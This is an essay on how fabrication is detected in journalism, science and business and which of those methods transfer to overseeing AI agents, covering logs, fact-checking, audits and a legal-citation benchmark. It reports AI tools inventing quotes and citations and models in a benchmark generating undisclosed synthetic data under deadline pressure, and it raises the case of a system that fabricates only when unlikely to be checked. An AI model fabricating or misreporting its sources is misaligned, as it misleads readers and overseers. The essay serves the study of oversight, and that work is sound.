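# How fabrication is caught in journalism and science, and which methods work on AI agents

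## What counts as fabrication, and what any method of catching it needs

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article that included quotations from a real person that an AI tool had invented. Two days later the site withdrew the article, calling the episode "a serious failure of our standards" in its *Editor's Note* (2026).

Newsrooms and laboratories dealt with invented material long before AI, and they have developed ways to catch it. Fact-checkers call sources back, rivals repeat experiments, and auditors ask to see the notebooks. AI agents (AI systems that take many steps by themselves) now write reports, scientific papers and briefs that rely on sources in the same way. Whether the old methods work on agents depends on what the checker is trying to catch and on the usually unstated conditions that each method requires.

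### One number and four ways to get it wrong

An attributed claim is a statement that its author presents as based on a named person, document, dataset or experiment. Suppose a report says that a survey of 400 nurses found 62% support for twelve-hour shifts. That sentence contains two claims, one about nurses and one about a survey. Fabrication concerns the second, which is false if nobody asked 400 nurses, even if 62% of nurses do support twelve-hour shifts.

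Fabrication is presenting a made-up quote, source, event, datum or result as real. For example, a person or an AI might report a plausible sample size and percentage for a survey that never took place. For the medical research it funds, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines fabrication more narrowly, as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, 2024). That definition fits laboratory research but leaves out most of what a newspaper could invent.

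Falsification alters or omits part of something real, so that the report misstates what the work found. Suppose the survey did take place, and 216 of the 400 nurses (54%) were in favour. An author who deletes 52 of the opponents from the file now has 216 supporters out of 348, or 62%, and can still write "400 nurses" in the text. Simply changing 54% to 62% in the report is also falsification.

Misattribution means attributing a real statement or number to the wrong source, experiment or run. The 62% might belong to a survey of hospital doctors, or to the same nurses' answer to a question about pay. Misattribution is easy to overlook because a search of the author's files for "62%" will find it. Commentators on AI tend to call such cases fabrication too. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond fabrication* that the word suggests the wrong remedy, a search for invented numbers.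 They labelled agent-written papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, under a different experiment, metric or run.

A false figure can also be a typing mistake, as when a survey found 26% and the author typed 62%. HHS excludes honest error from research misconduct but doesn't define the term. Its Office of Research Integrity (ORI) proposed a definition, then removed it after most commenters said it was unnecessary. A workable reading is a mistake that the author didn't intend, didn't know about and took ordinary care to avoid.

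All four versions of the sentence read the same, and only the data behind them differ. The first has no data, the second has a file that shows 54% or has rows missing, the third has a file with 62% under a different heading, and the fourth has a file that shows 26%. The files don't always show which case applies. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no entry to support a number, they labelled it "not found" rather than fabricated, since an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. Similarly, an empty folder is weak evidence that nobody surveyed any nurses.

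Some cases are borderline. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps in the trade publication Press Gazette, records that the New York Times printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. This is fabrication, even though the views may well have been his, because the quotation marks presented the AI's words as his. The list also includes the Australian site Crikey, which took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's policy. Using AI may break a rule, but it isn't fabrication by itself.

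NIH (2026), the US National Institutes of Health, warns researchers that presenting AI-generated, non-existent references as real could be data fabrication. ORI seems to read the rule more narrowly. Under its August 2026 guidance, as summarized in the consultancy Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a made-up citation may fall outside the legal definition unless the references themselves serve as data, as they do in a literature review. This distinction matters to a misconduct committee, but much less to a reader looking for a paper that doesn't exist. In the broader sense of the word, an invented source is a fabrication wherever it appears.

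Made-up data can also be legitimate if the author labels them, and researchers often use synthetic data. The definition of fabrication requires "presenting as real". In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models research tasks with the data missing. All seven generated synthetic data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed this.

### False attribution and intent

To find that a human researcher committed misconduct, HHS or a university must show more than a false claim. It must show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must also show that the charge is more likely true than not. HHS defines recklessness here as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". According to Ankura, the 2026 guidance does not change that standard when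 generative AI is involved.

This is sensible where the result is a punishment, because a misconduct finding can end a career and nobody should lose theirs for accidentally swapping digits.

Someone who oversees an AI agent mostly has a different job, which is to find out whether people can rely on what the agent wrote. A useful concept for this is false attribution, which means attributing a claim to a source that does not support it, whatever the reason. The invented percentage, the altered one, the one from the doctors' survey and the mistyped one all qualify. In each case, the overseer looks for the survey and then for the number in it, and the first repair is to correct or remove the sentence. The overseer can do all of this without settling the hard question of whether a language model intends anything, or knows in any meaningful sense that the survey never happened.

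The cause of a false statement matters for what happens next. An invented survey gives much more reason to distrust the next page than a swapped digit does, and a system that invented things only when nobody was likely to check would be much harder to catch than one that slipped at random. So once the first false attribution turns up, investigators face something like the question of intent, but they can treat it as a question about behaviour, namely in what circumstances the system fabricates and how often. They can answer that by varying the circumstances, without settling what the system intended. When Yang and colleagues removed the explicit pressure to finish from their instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell sharply, although the models went on synthesising data as often as before.

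Intent, or at least recklessness, still matters when judging the people involved. A researcher who knows that AI tools invent references and submits their output without reading it seems close to what HHS meant by reckless.

Whether a machine wrote something is a separate question from whether it is true. ORI tells institutions that proof of misconduct has to go beyond the output of AI detectors, which are programs that guess whether a text came from a machine. If a detector correctly flags the nurses paragraph as machine-written, that doesn't show whether the 62% figure is true.

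### What an AI agent does and what it leaves behind

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that operates autonomously to achieve goals. The agent uses tools such as web browsers and code executors, makes decisions in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does this "with little to no human oversight", which matters to anyone checking the result.

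Suppose a hospital asks an agent for a report on shift patterns. The agent's language model writes a request to search the web. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then requests a page, requests a spreadsheet, and writes a few lines of code to count the answers in it. Each result or error message feeds into the next step until the run ends. If the spreadsheet is empty, that result is also added to the text, and the model either reports the problem or carries on regardless. The test agent that Yang and colleagues built had separate commands for ending a run, "done" when the task was finished and "quit" to report that it was impossible.

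The agent produces a document and usually a folder of working material. In the research benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the folder held the paper and its source text, along with the code, configuration files, logs and every result file that the agent wrote. The number of papers can also be large. Yang and colleagues mention an automated research system, FARS, that completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human intervention in February 2026. That is about one paper every two and a quarter hours, and few people could check a paper properly in that time.

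A log is the stored record of what the agent searched, read, ran and wrote. By Dubois and colleagues' account it can contain:

- what went into the model, such as instructions and users' messages
- what came out of it, including replies, requests to use tools and any reasoning it wrote down along the way
- what the tools returned, for example the text of a web page or the output of a program
- timestamps, error codes and similar bookkeeping

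Some of these entries deserve more trust than others. The harness records what a tool returned, so that entry is evidence from outside the model. The written reasoning is the model's account of itself, and a checker should treat it roughly as an editor treats a reporter's explanation of where a quote came from. The most useful thing in a log is therefore a claim's provenance, the path from the claim back to the source or computation that produced it. For the nurses, that path would run from a sentence in the report to an output of 0.62, then to the program that counted the rows, and then to the spreadsheet with 400 rows.

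However, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent logs, concludes that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. Part of the reason is that a logging system records only what its builders set it up to record. Some systems keep the tool results, while others keep little more than the timing and status of each step. A log also shows what the agent read, but not whether it was true. If the web page about the nurses was itself invented, the provenance will still look spotless. Fabrication is harder to catch when an agent opens an empty spreadsheet, writes a program to generate 400 plausible answers, and then counts them. The resulting 62% is the output of a real computation, so a checker who traces the number back one step will pass it. The checker has to go back a second step to find that no nurse answered anything.

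### Detection channels and the four conditions

A detection channel is a route by which a fabrication comes to light. Seven of them matter in journalism and science, and the nurses can illustrate each:

- Source checks: a reader opens the survey that the report cites and looks for the 62%.
- Records of the work: a checker asks for the questionnaires, the data file or the log, and looks for the entry that produced the number.
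- Statistical tests: an analyst asks whether the figures are arithmetically possible, and whether they look like answers from real people.
- People named: the hospital that supposedly hosted the survey reads about it and objects.
- Rivals: another team runs its own survey, or reruns the analysis, and gets a different answer.
- Insiders: a colleague who knows that nobody ever sent out the questionnaires tells someone.
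- Random audits: an institution picks reports by lot and checks them whether or not anyone is suspicious.

These activities all depend on the same four conditions, which are easiest to see in a simpler case. A newspaper quotes the mayor as saying she will close the town's swimming pool. She never said this, and when she reads the article she phones the editor. The paper prints a correction the next day.

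Catching a fabricated quote requires evidence of the truth, and here the mayor remembers what she said. Someone also needs a reason to check, and she has a strong one because the quote could lose her the votes of swimmers. She is independent of the author, since she doesn't work for the reporter and her memory doesn't come from the reporter's notebook. Finally, someone has to listen to her complaint, and the editor takes her call and is willing to ask for the notes.

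If any one of these conditions is missing, the false quote probably stands. If the mayor talked for two hours at a public meeting and can't recall her exact words, she can only suspect that the quote is false. If the quote makes her sound wittier than she is, she may not object. If she asks her press officer, and the press officer invented the line with the reporter, she is relying on someone who helped fabricate it. And if the editor always believes the star reporter over a politician, meeting the other three conditions won't get the quote corrected.

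One person can meet all the conditions, as the mayor does, but they can also be split among several parties, and with AI agents they often are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the people who read an agent's report often never see the code, the logs or the intermediate files, so one party holds the evidence and another has the reason to want it. Independence from an agent also requires more than having no loyalty to it, because a second copy of the same model may well find the same invented survey plausible, for the same reasons.

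The nurses' survey also has no one in the mayor's position, because the report names no individual nurse who could read it and find words she never said. A nurse who reads the report and doesn't remember a questionnaire will reasonably assume that the researchers asked 400 others. The manager who has to set the shifts has the most reason to check, but has probably read only the summary.

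## Who caught the known cases, and what the known cases leave out

Scientific frauds mostly come to light through people who work near the fraudster. Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012), in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, listed how 40 notorious cases came out. Junior colleagues had recently reported the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel for inventing data, and the three wanted to look at other cases before anyone based reforms on Stapel's. Whistleblowers played a part in 21 of the 40, in two of them together with a reviewer or a committee. Audits exposed five frauds, as one did the American anaesthetist Scott Reuben's. Outside readers who saw inconsistencies exposed another five, like the physicists who noticed Jan Hendrik Schön's repeated graphs. Failed replications exposed only four, and the last five came out in other ways.

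The 40 cases are a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to find rather than drawn at random. A fraud exposed by a junior researcher makes a better story than one discovered by an administrator, so a list of notorious cases may contain too many whistleblowers. But it would take a lot of bias to produce a gap of 21 to four.

Stroebe and colleagues call it a myth that science corrects itself, at least when it comes to fraud. Scientists expect reviewers to stop bad papers before publication, and other laboratories to fail to reproduce whatever gets past the reviewers. Both safeguards are likely to be weak against fraud. Reviewers usually see a manuscript without the raw data, and a competent fraudster invents data that look like what a reviewer expects. A failed replication rarely points to fraud by itself, because it has many innocent explanations, such as a different sample, a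 clumsier technician or bad luck.

One objection to Stroebe and colleagues is that failed replications often start the suspicion that an insider later acts on. Suppose a doctoral student spends a year failing to reproduce her supervisor's result, then looks for the original data, finds none and goes to the dean. A table of discoveries will list her as a whistleblower, although she would not have looked for the data if the experiment had worked. I think that the objection is largely right about how suspicion starts, but that Stroebe and colleagues are right that the proof comes from insiders.

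 Someone who oversees an AI agent can use both, with a rerun as the alarm and the records as the evidence.

### Frauds in companies

Economists have counted corporate frauds more carefully than anyone has counted the famous scientific ones. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that involved small or foreign companies or looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. The frauds are alleged because the companies settled before any verdict. For each case, the researchers read roughly 800 news articles to work out who had started the exposure. A year later, they coded all the cases again without looking at their first answers.

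No single group revealed most of the frauds. Employees revealed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 7%. Shareholders and law firms each revealed about 3%. These appear to be shares of the frauds that someone other than the company's management revealed. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, which suggests that journalists mostly pursue the biggest frauds.

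The SEC, the auditors and the industry regulators all had some official duty to watch these companies, and together they found 30% of the frauds. However, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's (2007) summary of an earlier draft, auditors had to disclose any fraud they found but did not have to search for it, and industry regulators weren't responsible for looking for financial fraud at all.

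Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard it is for each party to learn the truth. Employees come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to search for it in a mass of other information. Rewards matter too. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. This applies most often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. People with an official duty can also catch more fraud when they are under enough pressure. After the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in scandal, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%.

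Part of the gap between the 17% for employees in business and the 21 whistleblowers in 40 scientific cases probably reflects a real difference in how much insiders matter, since analysts, journalists and regulators all follow a large public company, while hardly anyone follows a laboratory's data. But the cases were also coded differently. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever set off the events that exposed the fraud, so for Enron they named the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists in their count.

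Tips play a larger role in figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members submit cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025. Tips led to the detection of 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips account for roughly a quarter of all the cases. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

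Most of these cases are thefts, and only 6% involve false financial statements, so they're an imperfect guide to invented research. But many did involve fabricated records. In 39% of the cases the fraudster created fake physical documents to hide the scheme, and in 28% fake electronic ones. ACFE also reports that organisations that actively look for fraud, such as by monitoring or reconciling accounts, can uncover it up to four times faster than those that learn of it through a confession, by accident or from the police. A method that catches few of the cases may therefore still catch them early.

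### Who notices AI mishaps in the press

Much less data is available for journalism. Lasorsa and Dai (2007), in *Newsroom's Normal Accident?*, studied ten cases of journalistic deception, too few to support percentages. For fabrication involving AI, Tobitt's running list is more useful. By mid-October 2026 it had 33 entries, and in 19 of them it is reasonably clear who noticed the problem.

| Who noticed | Entries | Example |
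|---|---|---|
| Another newsroom, or an editor elsewhere | 9 | The Dutch newspaper NRC found unverifiable quotes in 15 of 53 blog posts by its own former editor-in-chief |
| Readers | 4 | A reader told the New York Times that a book review resembled one in the Guardian |
| The person whose name or work was involved | 3 | A Dutch author saw that Harper's Bazaar had described the plot of his book wrongly |
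| The publication's own editors | 2 | The Toronto magazine The Grind realised that a writer describing local restaurants lived outside Canada |
| An AI company | 1 | OpenAI found accounts originating in Iran that had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines |
| Not stated | 14 | The New York Times "learned" that its quotation from Pierre Poilievre was an AI summary |

One entry, the case of the apparently fictitious freelancer Margaux Blanchard, fits two rows. Wired removed a Blanchard article after an odd request for payment, but other publications acted only after Press Gazette started asking questions, so the case is counted here under other newsrooms. The list also includes some cases of undisclosed AI use in which nobody invented anything.

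This table probably overstates how often rival newsrooms catch fabrication, because Tobitt's employer, Press Gazette, investigated some of the nine cases itself and so already knew about them. Insiders hardly appear, in sharp contrast to science, but some may be hidden in the first row because journalists protect their sources.

Several editors caught fake writers through clues that had nothing to do with the article. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline. Türkiye Today grew warier of a supposed Canadian investigative reporter when he refused a video call. Such clues don't help with an agent that works openly for the organisation that reads its reports, because it sends no invoice and everyone already knows it isn't a person. The editor has only the text, the sources and whatever the agent left behind.

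### Why caught cases are a poor guide

All of these tallies count only frauds that somebody caught, so they show which channels catch fraud but not which frauds escape. The difference between detected and actual fraud can be large.

The useful measure of a detection channel is its recall, the share of real fabrications that it flags, and nobody can calculate recall from the caught cases alone. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports containing 50 invented quotes from living people and 50 invented surveys. The people quoted notice and report 20 of the quotes, and readers notice one of the surveys. Complaints from the people quoted caught only 20 of the 100 fabrications, but they account for 95% of the 21 that the organisation knows about. A manager who reads this record will conclude that complaints catch nearly everything and that the agent mostly invents quotes, even though half of its inventions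 were surveys.

The same problem affects the four replications in the scientific cases. That count could be low because replication is bad at exposing fraud or because scientists seldom repeat each other's experiments. Audits had five successes, and their success rate might be excellent, but the 40 cases don't show how many audits were carried out. Peer review is at a further disadvantage in such a count because a fraudulent paper that a reviewer stops before publication is unlikely to become notorious.

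Selection also affects what people believe about fraudsters. The known ones may be the careless, the greedy and those who had observant colleagues. A researcher who invents a modest, expected result in a field where nobody shares data would be unlikely to appear in any of these lists. The invented survey of 400 nurses is an example.

Occasionally a first discovery leads someone to check everything, which reveals some of the problems that had been missed. The technology site CNET had published 77 articles written with an AI tool when critics pointed out factual errors in one of them. Its editors audited the whole set and issued corrections to 41, according to Tobitt. Only a small number needed substantial correction, and many of the faults were errors rather than fabrications, but readers' complaints alone had not revealed how many articles were faulty.

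### Estimating the hidden part

Researchers have tried two main ways of estimating how much fraud goes uncaught. One is to survey people anonymously. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Among respondents asked about colleagues instead, about 14% reported falsification.

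The 2% figure is probably too low, because some guilty scientists will lie even on an anonymous form. The 14% figure could be too high as a share of fraudsters, because ten people in a department may all be thinking of the same professor. Even 2% of the world's researchers would be many thousands of people, far more than the known cases.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands using randomised response, a method meant to make confession safer. In a typical version, each respondent privately rolls dice and must answer "yes" on certain rolls, whatever the truth is. Nobody can then treat a single "yes" as a confession, but the survey team knows how many forced answers to expect and can subtract them from the total. They estimated that in the previous three years, about 4% of respondents had fabricated data and about 4% had falsified data. These estimates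 are higher than Fanelli's figure despite covering a shorter period, although the researchers who answered may differ from those who didn't.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) takes the other approach, which doesn't rely on people being honest. It compares how often old frauds came to light in two groups of companies after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor: those that had been Andersen's clients and those with other auditors. About a fifth of large US public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. They suddenly had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's, and journalists and investors were watching them too.

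The calculation is short. The share of companies exposed equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Assume that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud among Andersen's former clients. The share committing fraud then cancels out:

chance of being caught in normal times = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed

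If 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients were exposed, for example, the normal chance of being caught would be one in three. The actual estimates ranged from 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected to 52% for SEC accounting enforcement actions. Dyck and colleagues settle on 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, and estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

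Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000. They found no sign that Andersen's were worse, which supports the assumption of equal fraud despite the firm's notoriety. The assumption that scrutiny caught everything is surely false, but if it missed some frauds, then even fewer than a third come to light in normal times. The share would also be lower if the scandals made people watch the other companies more closely. So one-third is better read as an upper limit for this kind of fraud than as a central estimate. It doesn't carry over to science or to AI agents, where the evidence and the people looking for it are different.

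The same design can also be used on AI agents. An overseer can pick some of an agent's reports at random, check them far more thoroughly than usual, and compare the number of fabrications found with the number that ordinary checking finds. Random selection makes the two groups comparable. An overseer can also give an agent the same task a hundred times with the data missing, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and count how often it invents the data, which no one could do with Stapel. The count is a good guide to the agent's ordinary work only to the extent that the test resembles that work.

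## Checking that a cited source exists and says what is claimed

The most direct way to catch a false attribution is to find the cited source and read it. A checker can do this before publication, without waiting for a rival or an insider to come forward. Some American magazines have employed people to do it since the 1920s.

### How a magazine checks a story

Rolzhausen (2023), in *Word by Word, Line by Line*, describes how she checked part of a long article in the Atlantic about the ideology of the Islamic State. Four of her steps matter most for catching fabrication:

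1. Mark every claim that could be wrong. Rolzhausen underlines the facts in red pencil, and the author tells her where each one came from. In the older paper system that Nieman Storyboard (2025) recalls, each marked fact also had a number that led to an entry in a list of sources.
2. Go to the source without going through the writer. The checker phones the people whom the writer interviewed and reads the documents herself.
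3. Compare the wording, including whether the words came from the person named.
4. Compare the meaning. A quote can be accurate and still not support what the article makes of it.

The last two steps caught different problems in the Islamic State article. The author had attributed one view to friends of a young Australian supporter of the group. The Australian told Rolzhausen that he got it from someone he talked to in chat rooms, not a friend, and the magazine changed the line. He had also told the author that leaders who failed to appoint a caliphate would "remove themselves from Islam". Two other people in the article thought this was too strong, and he softened it when Rolzhausen asked him directly.

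Checking one article this way can take months, and few publications attempt it. Editors at daily newspapers tend to look up only what seems wrong, according to Big If True's *Reporter fraud underscores lack of industry standard for factchecking*. At the Jackson Free Press, a small weekly in Mississippi, reporters check each other's stories fact by fact. Its editor said these checks find errors in most stories and once exposed plagiarism, but had never turned up an invented source.

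The usual weakness is to compare the article with the writer's own notes instead of contacting the source. Stephen Glass of the New Republic forged notes to pass this kind of check. Phoning the source is much better, but it can fail too. In 2020 the Atlantic retracted an article whose author had persuaded a source called Sloane to say falsely that she had a child. Sloane confirmed the claim when the fact-checker asked her, as News Literacy Matters (2020) recounts.

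An AI agent's equivalent of the notebook is its summary of what it read. If a second model compares the finished report with that summary, it will pass any quote that the agent invented while summarising. To catch such a quote, the second model has to fetch the page again.

### Janet Cooke's biography

In September 1980 the Washington Post printed "Jimmy's World" on its front page, Janet Cooke's account of an eight-year-old heroin addict who did not exist. *THE PLAYERS* (Green, 1981), the report by the newspaper's ombudsman, explains how the story was published and how it was exposed.

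Cooke said that she had promised the family anonymity, so her editors never asked for the mother's name or the address. One of them, Milton Coleman, asked someone who knew about heroin whether users inject it the way Cooke described, and they do. This made the story more plausible but gave no evidence that it had happened. The paper's lawyer then suggested removing details that might identify the family, so a man from Atlanta became a man from "the South", which left readers with even less to check. The police searched the city for 17 days and found nobody, but the editors could explain that, since the mother might have taken the boy away.

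The story won a Pulitzer Prize in April 1981, and the Associated Press sent out short biographies of the winners. Editors at the Toledo Blade, where Cooke used to work, saw that hers didn't match what they knew. It listed a degree from Vassar College, a master's from the University of Toledo and study at the Sorbonne. Vassar's records showed one year of classes, and Toledo had never awarded her a master's. The Associated Press's questions prompted Vassar to phone the Post.

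After that, the story collapsed within a day. Coleman phoned Vassar's registrar while Cooke stood by. Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, asked her to say two words in Portuguese, one of the four languages on her form, and she couldn't. That night three editors went through her 145 pages of notes, which no editor at the paper had inspected before. They found no sign that she had interviewed a child addict, and she confessed before morning.

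The false degree exposed Cooke because someone else held the records, whereas nobody could hold records of an anonymous boy. The Post could have found the problem itself, because her prize form contradicted the résumé in her personnel file. It could also have read her notes, which she had not forged. Many newspapers later required reporters to tell an editor who their unnamed sources were, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The fabulist who changed journalism* (2016).

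An overseer can use this approach by checking the easiest claims first and treating an invented one as a warning about the rest. If the easy claims are accurate, that is much weaker evidence that the harder ones are too, because an agent might cite open web pages accurately and invent the contents of a report it couldn't download.

### Freelancers with invented sources

In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, received a proposal from a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. She wanted to write about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find nothing about the town online and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. He asked to see the requests,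 and she ignored the question. The town does not exist (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*).

Blanchard's excuse was a good one, because a secret place would leave few traces. But it mentioned documents, and Furedi could ask for those.

Another editor caught Blanchard by accident. When turning down her proposal, the editor made up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that Blanchard wrote back promising to interview the made-up source. An overseer could do this deliberately by adding a non-existent report to an agent's reading list and checking whether the agent claims to have read it. AI detectors did worse. When Wired became suspicious of the Blanchard article it had published, an editor ran it through two detectors, and both judged it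 likely to be written by a human.

Similar checks cast doubt on Victoria Goldiee's work that autumn. She offered The Local, a Toronto magazine, a story about private health care that already contained a quote from a local doctor, Danielle Martin. The magazine contacted Martin, who had never heard of Goldiee. Its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, then wrote to people Goldiee had quoted elsewhere. Juliet Pinto, whom one article called a psychology professor, teaches communications and had not spoken to any reporter about the research in question. Elaine Sutherland, an emerita professor in Scotland, had not spoken to Goldiee either, but said the quote attributed to her was "the sort of thing I might say".

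The editor who published Sutherland's quote said that nothing in the article had worried him, because the quotes were what he would have expected those people to say. Language models are very good at producing what a given person would probably say, so an editor who judges quotes by how plausible they sound will accept many invented ones. Pinto's wrong job title was a better clue to fabrication, but some texts contain no such clue. Hune-Brown found Goldiee's Guardian essay hard to check because it was written in the first person and quoted nobody.

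A fake author can also write an accurate article. In June 2026, Science published an article by an impostor using the name of a real journalist, Caroline Williams, and removed it three months later. The article was accurate, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*.

### A book that passed five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026 with more than 400 citations, after five editorial rounds and over 4,000 tracked changes. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of a quote attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotes made up by AI. By Rosenbaum's own count, 26 quotes failed verification (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*).

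Rosenbaum says that the editing caught the crude errors, such as dead links and false document numbers, but missed some that read well. One would expect this from editors who work mainly on the text. A smooth quote gives them no reason to check it, so convincing inventions remain after each round.

He also says that AI tools "fixed" some quotes during the editing. If so, a quote could have been accurate when someone checked it but false by the time the book went to press. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, describes a similar problem. He used an AI tool to polish a commentary and checked every citation, because he knew such tools invent them, but a journal editor still found a false reference that the tool had added.

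The check therefore has to come after the last edit. If the overseer keeps a copy of each verified quote, a program can compare the final text with those copies in seconds.

### One citation at four levels

Courts have collected many examples of false citations, and their strict citation format makes it easy to see where each one fails. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. In one of its examples, a plaintiff suing the video game company Take-Two cited *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991), for a quotation about judges' "inherent power to police themselves" and to punish parties who litigate in bad faith.

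**Does the source exist?** The citation "501 U.S. 32" refers to volume 501 of the United States Reports, page 32. A Supreme Court decision begins on that page, so the source exists. A plaintiff in Nevada failed this check by citing *Graham v. Nyquist*, a case that does not exist.

**Does it match its title?** The decision on that page is indeed *Chambers v. NASCO*. But in a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited a decision called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to an unrelated case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. For scientific papers, the check has to include the authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the correct conference, but every author was wrong.

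**Does it contain the quote?** The Chambers citation fails this check because the quoted words do not appear in the decision. A program can check this by searching the full text, as long as it allows for line breaks, hyphens and the square brackets that lawyers use to mark changes to a quotation.

**Does the source support the claim?** In *Chambers*, the Supreme Court did uphold a judge's inherent power to punish bad-faith conduct, so the plaintiff could have made the same point without the quotation marks. Such a misquotation does less damage than citing a real case that has nothing to do with the argument. Another lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the court had not discussed the subject. Checking only the case's name and number would not have caught this error.

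### How well AI models check citations

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to see whether AI models can do this work. It has 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the team planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court decided, which the team checked by hand.

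The team gave several models access to web search and to CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows what share of each kind of error two of these models found in the 390 test excerpts.

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
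| The quote has one or two words changed | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 83% | 66% |

With search, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall, compared with 58.2% without it. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained real errors, so for every 100 errors in the text, it also flagged about 120 correct passages. Its F1 score, which is high only when recall and precision are both high, was 55.0%.

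Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, was more cautious. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right, which gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%. A law clerk who must not miss a false citation might still prefer GPT-5 despite the false alarms. The test used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so current models can probably do at least this well.

However, the perfect scores in the first row overstate the models' ability. The team made sure that the planted cases did not exist by using made-up series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model could recognise some of these as fake without looking anything up, but an invented citation in a real brief usually names a real series.

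Many of the other failures come from missing evidence. Commercial publishers add the page numbers to court opinions, and free copies often lack them, which explains much of the poor result for wrong pages. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The test also contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. For one of these citations, GPT-5 searched the web, found another court document that cited the same decision, and correctly accepted the citation. Lawyers would look in Westlaw or another commercial database, but a single search can cost up to $100.

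The work is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half the excerpts contained no more than two case citations. The longest brief the team collected has over 1,000. GPT-5 often wasted steps by repeating a search that had found nothing, and more than a third of the misses the team examined happened because it reached its 30-step limit.

Better models won't necessarily remove the need to check citations. When Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, the share of false citations fell from about 25% to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous.

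### Invented references in scientific papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) is the largest count of invented references in science, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone.

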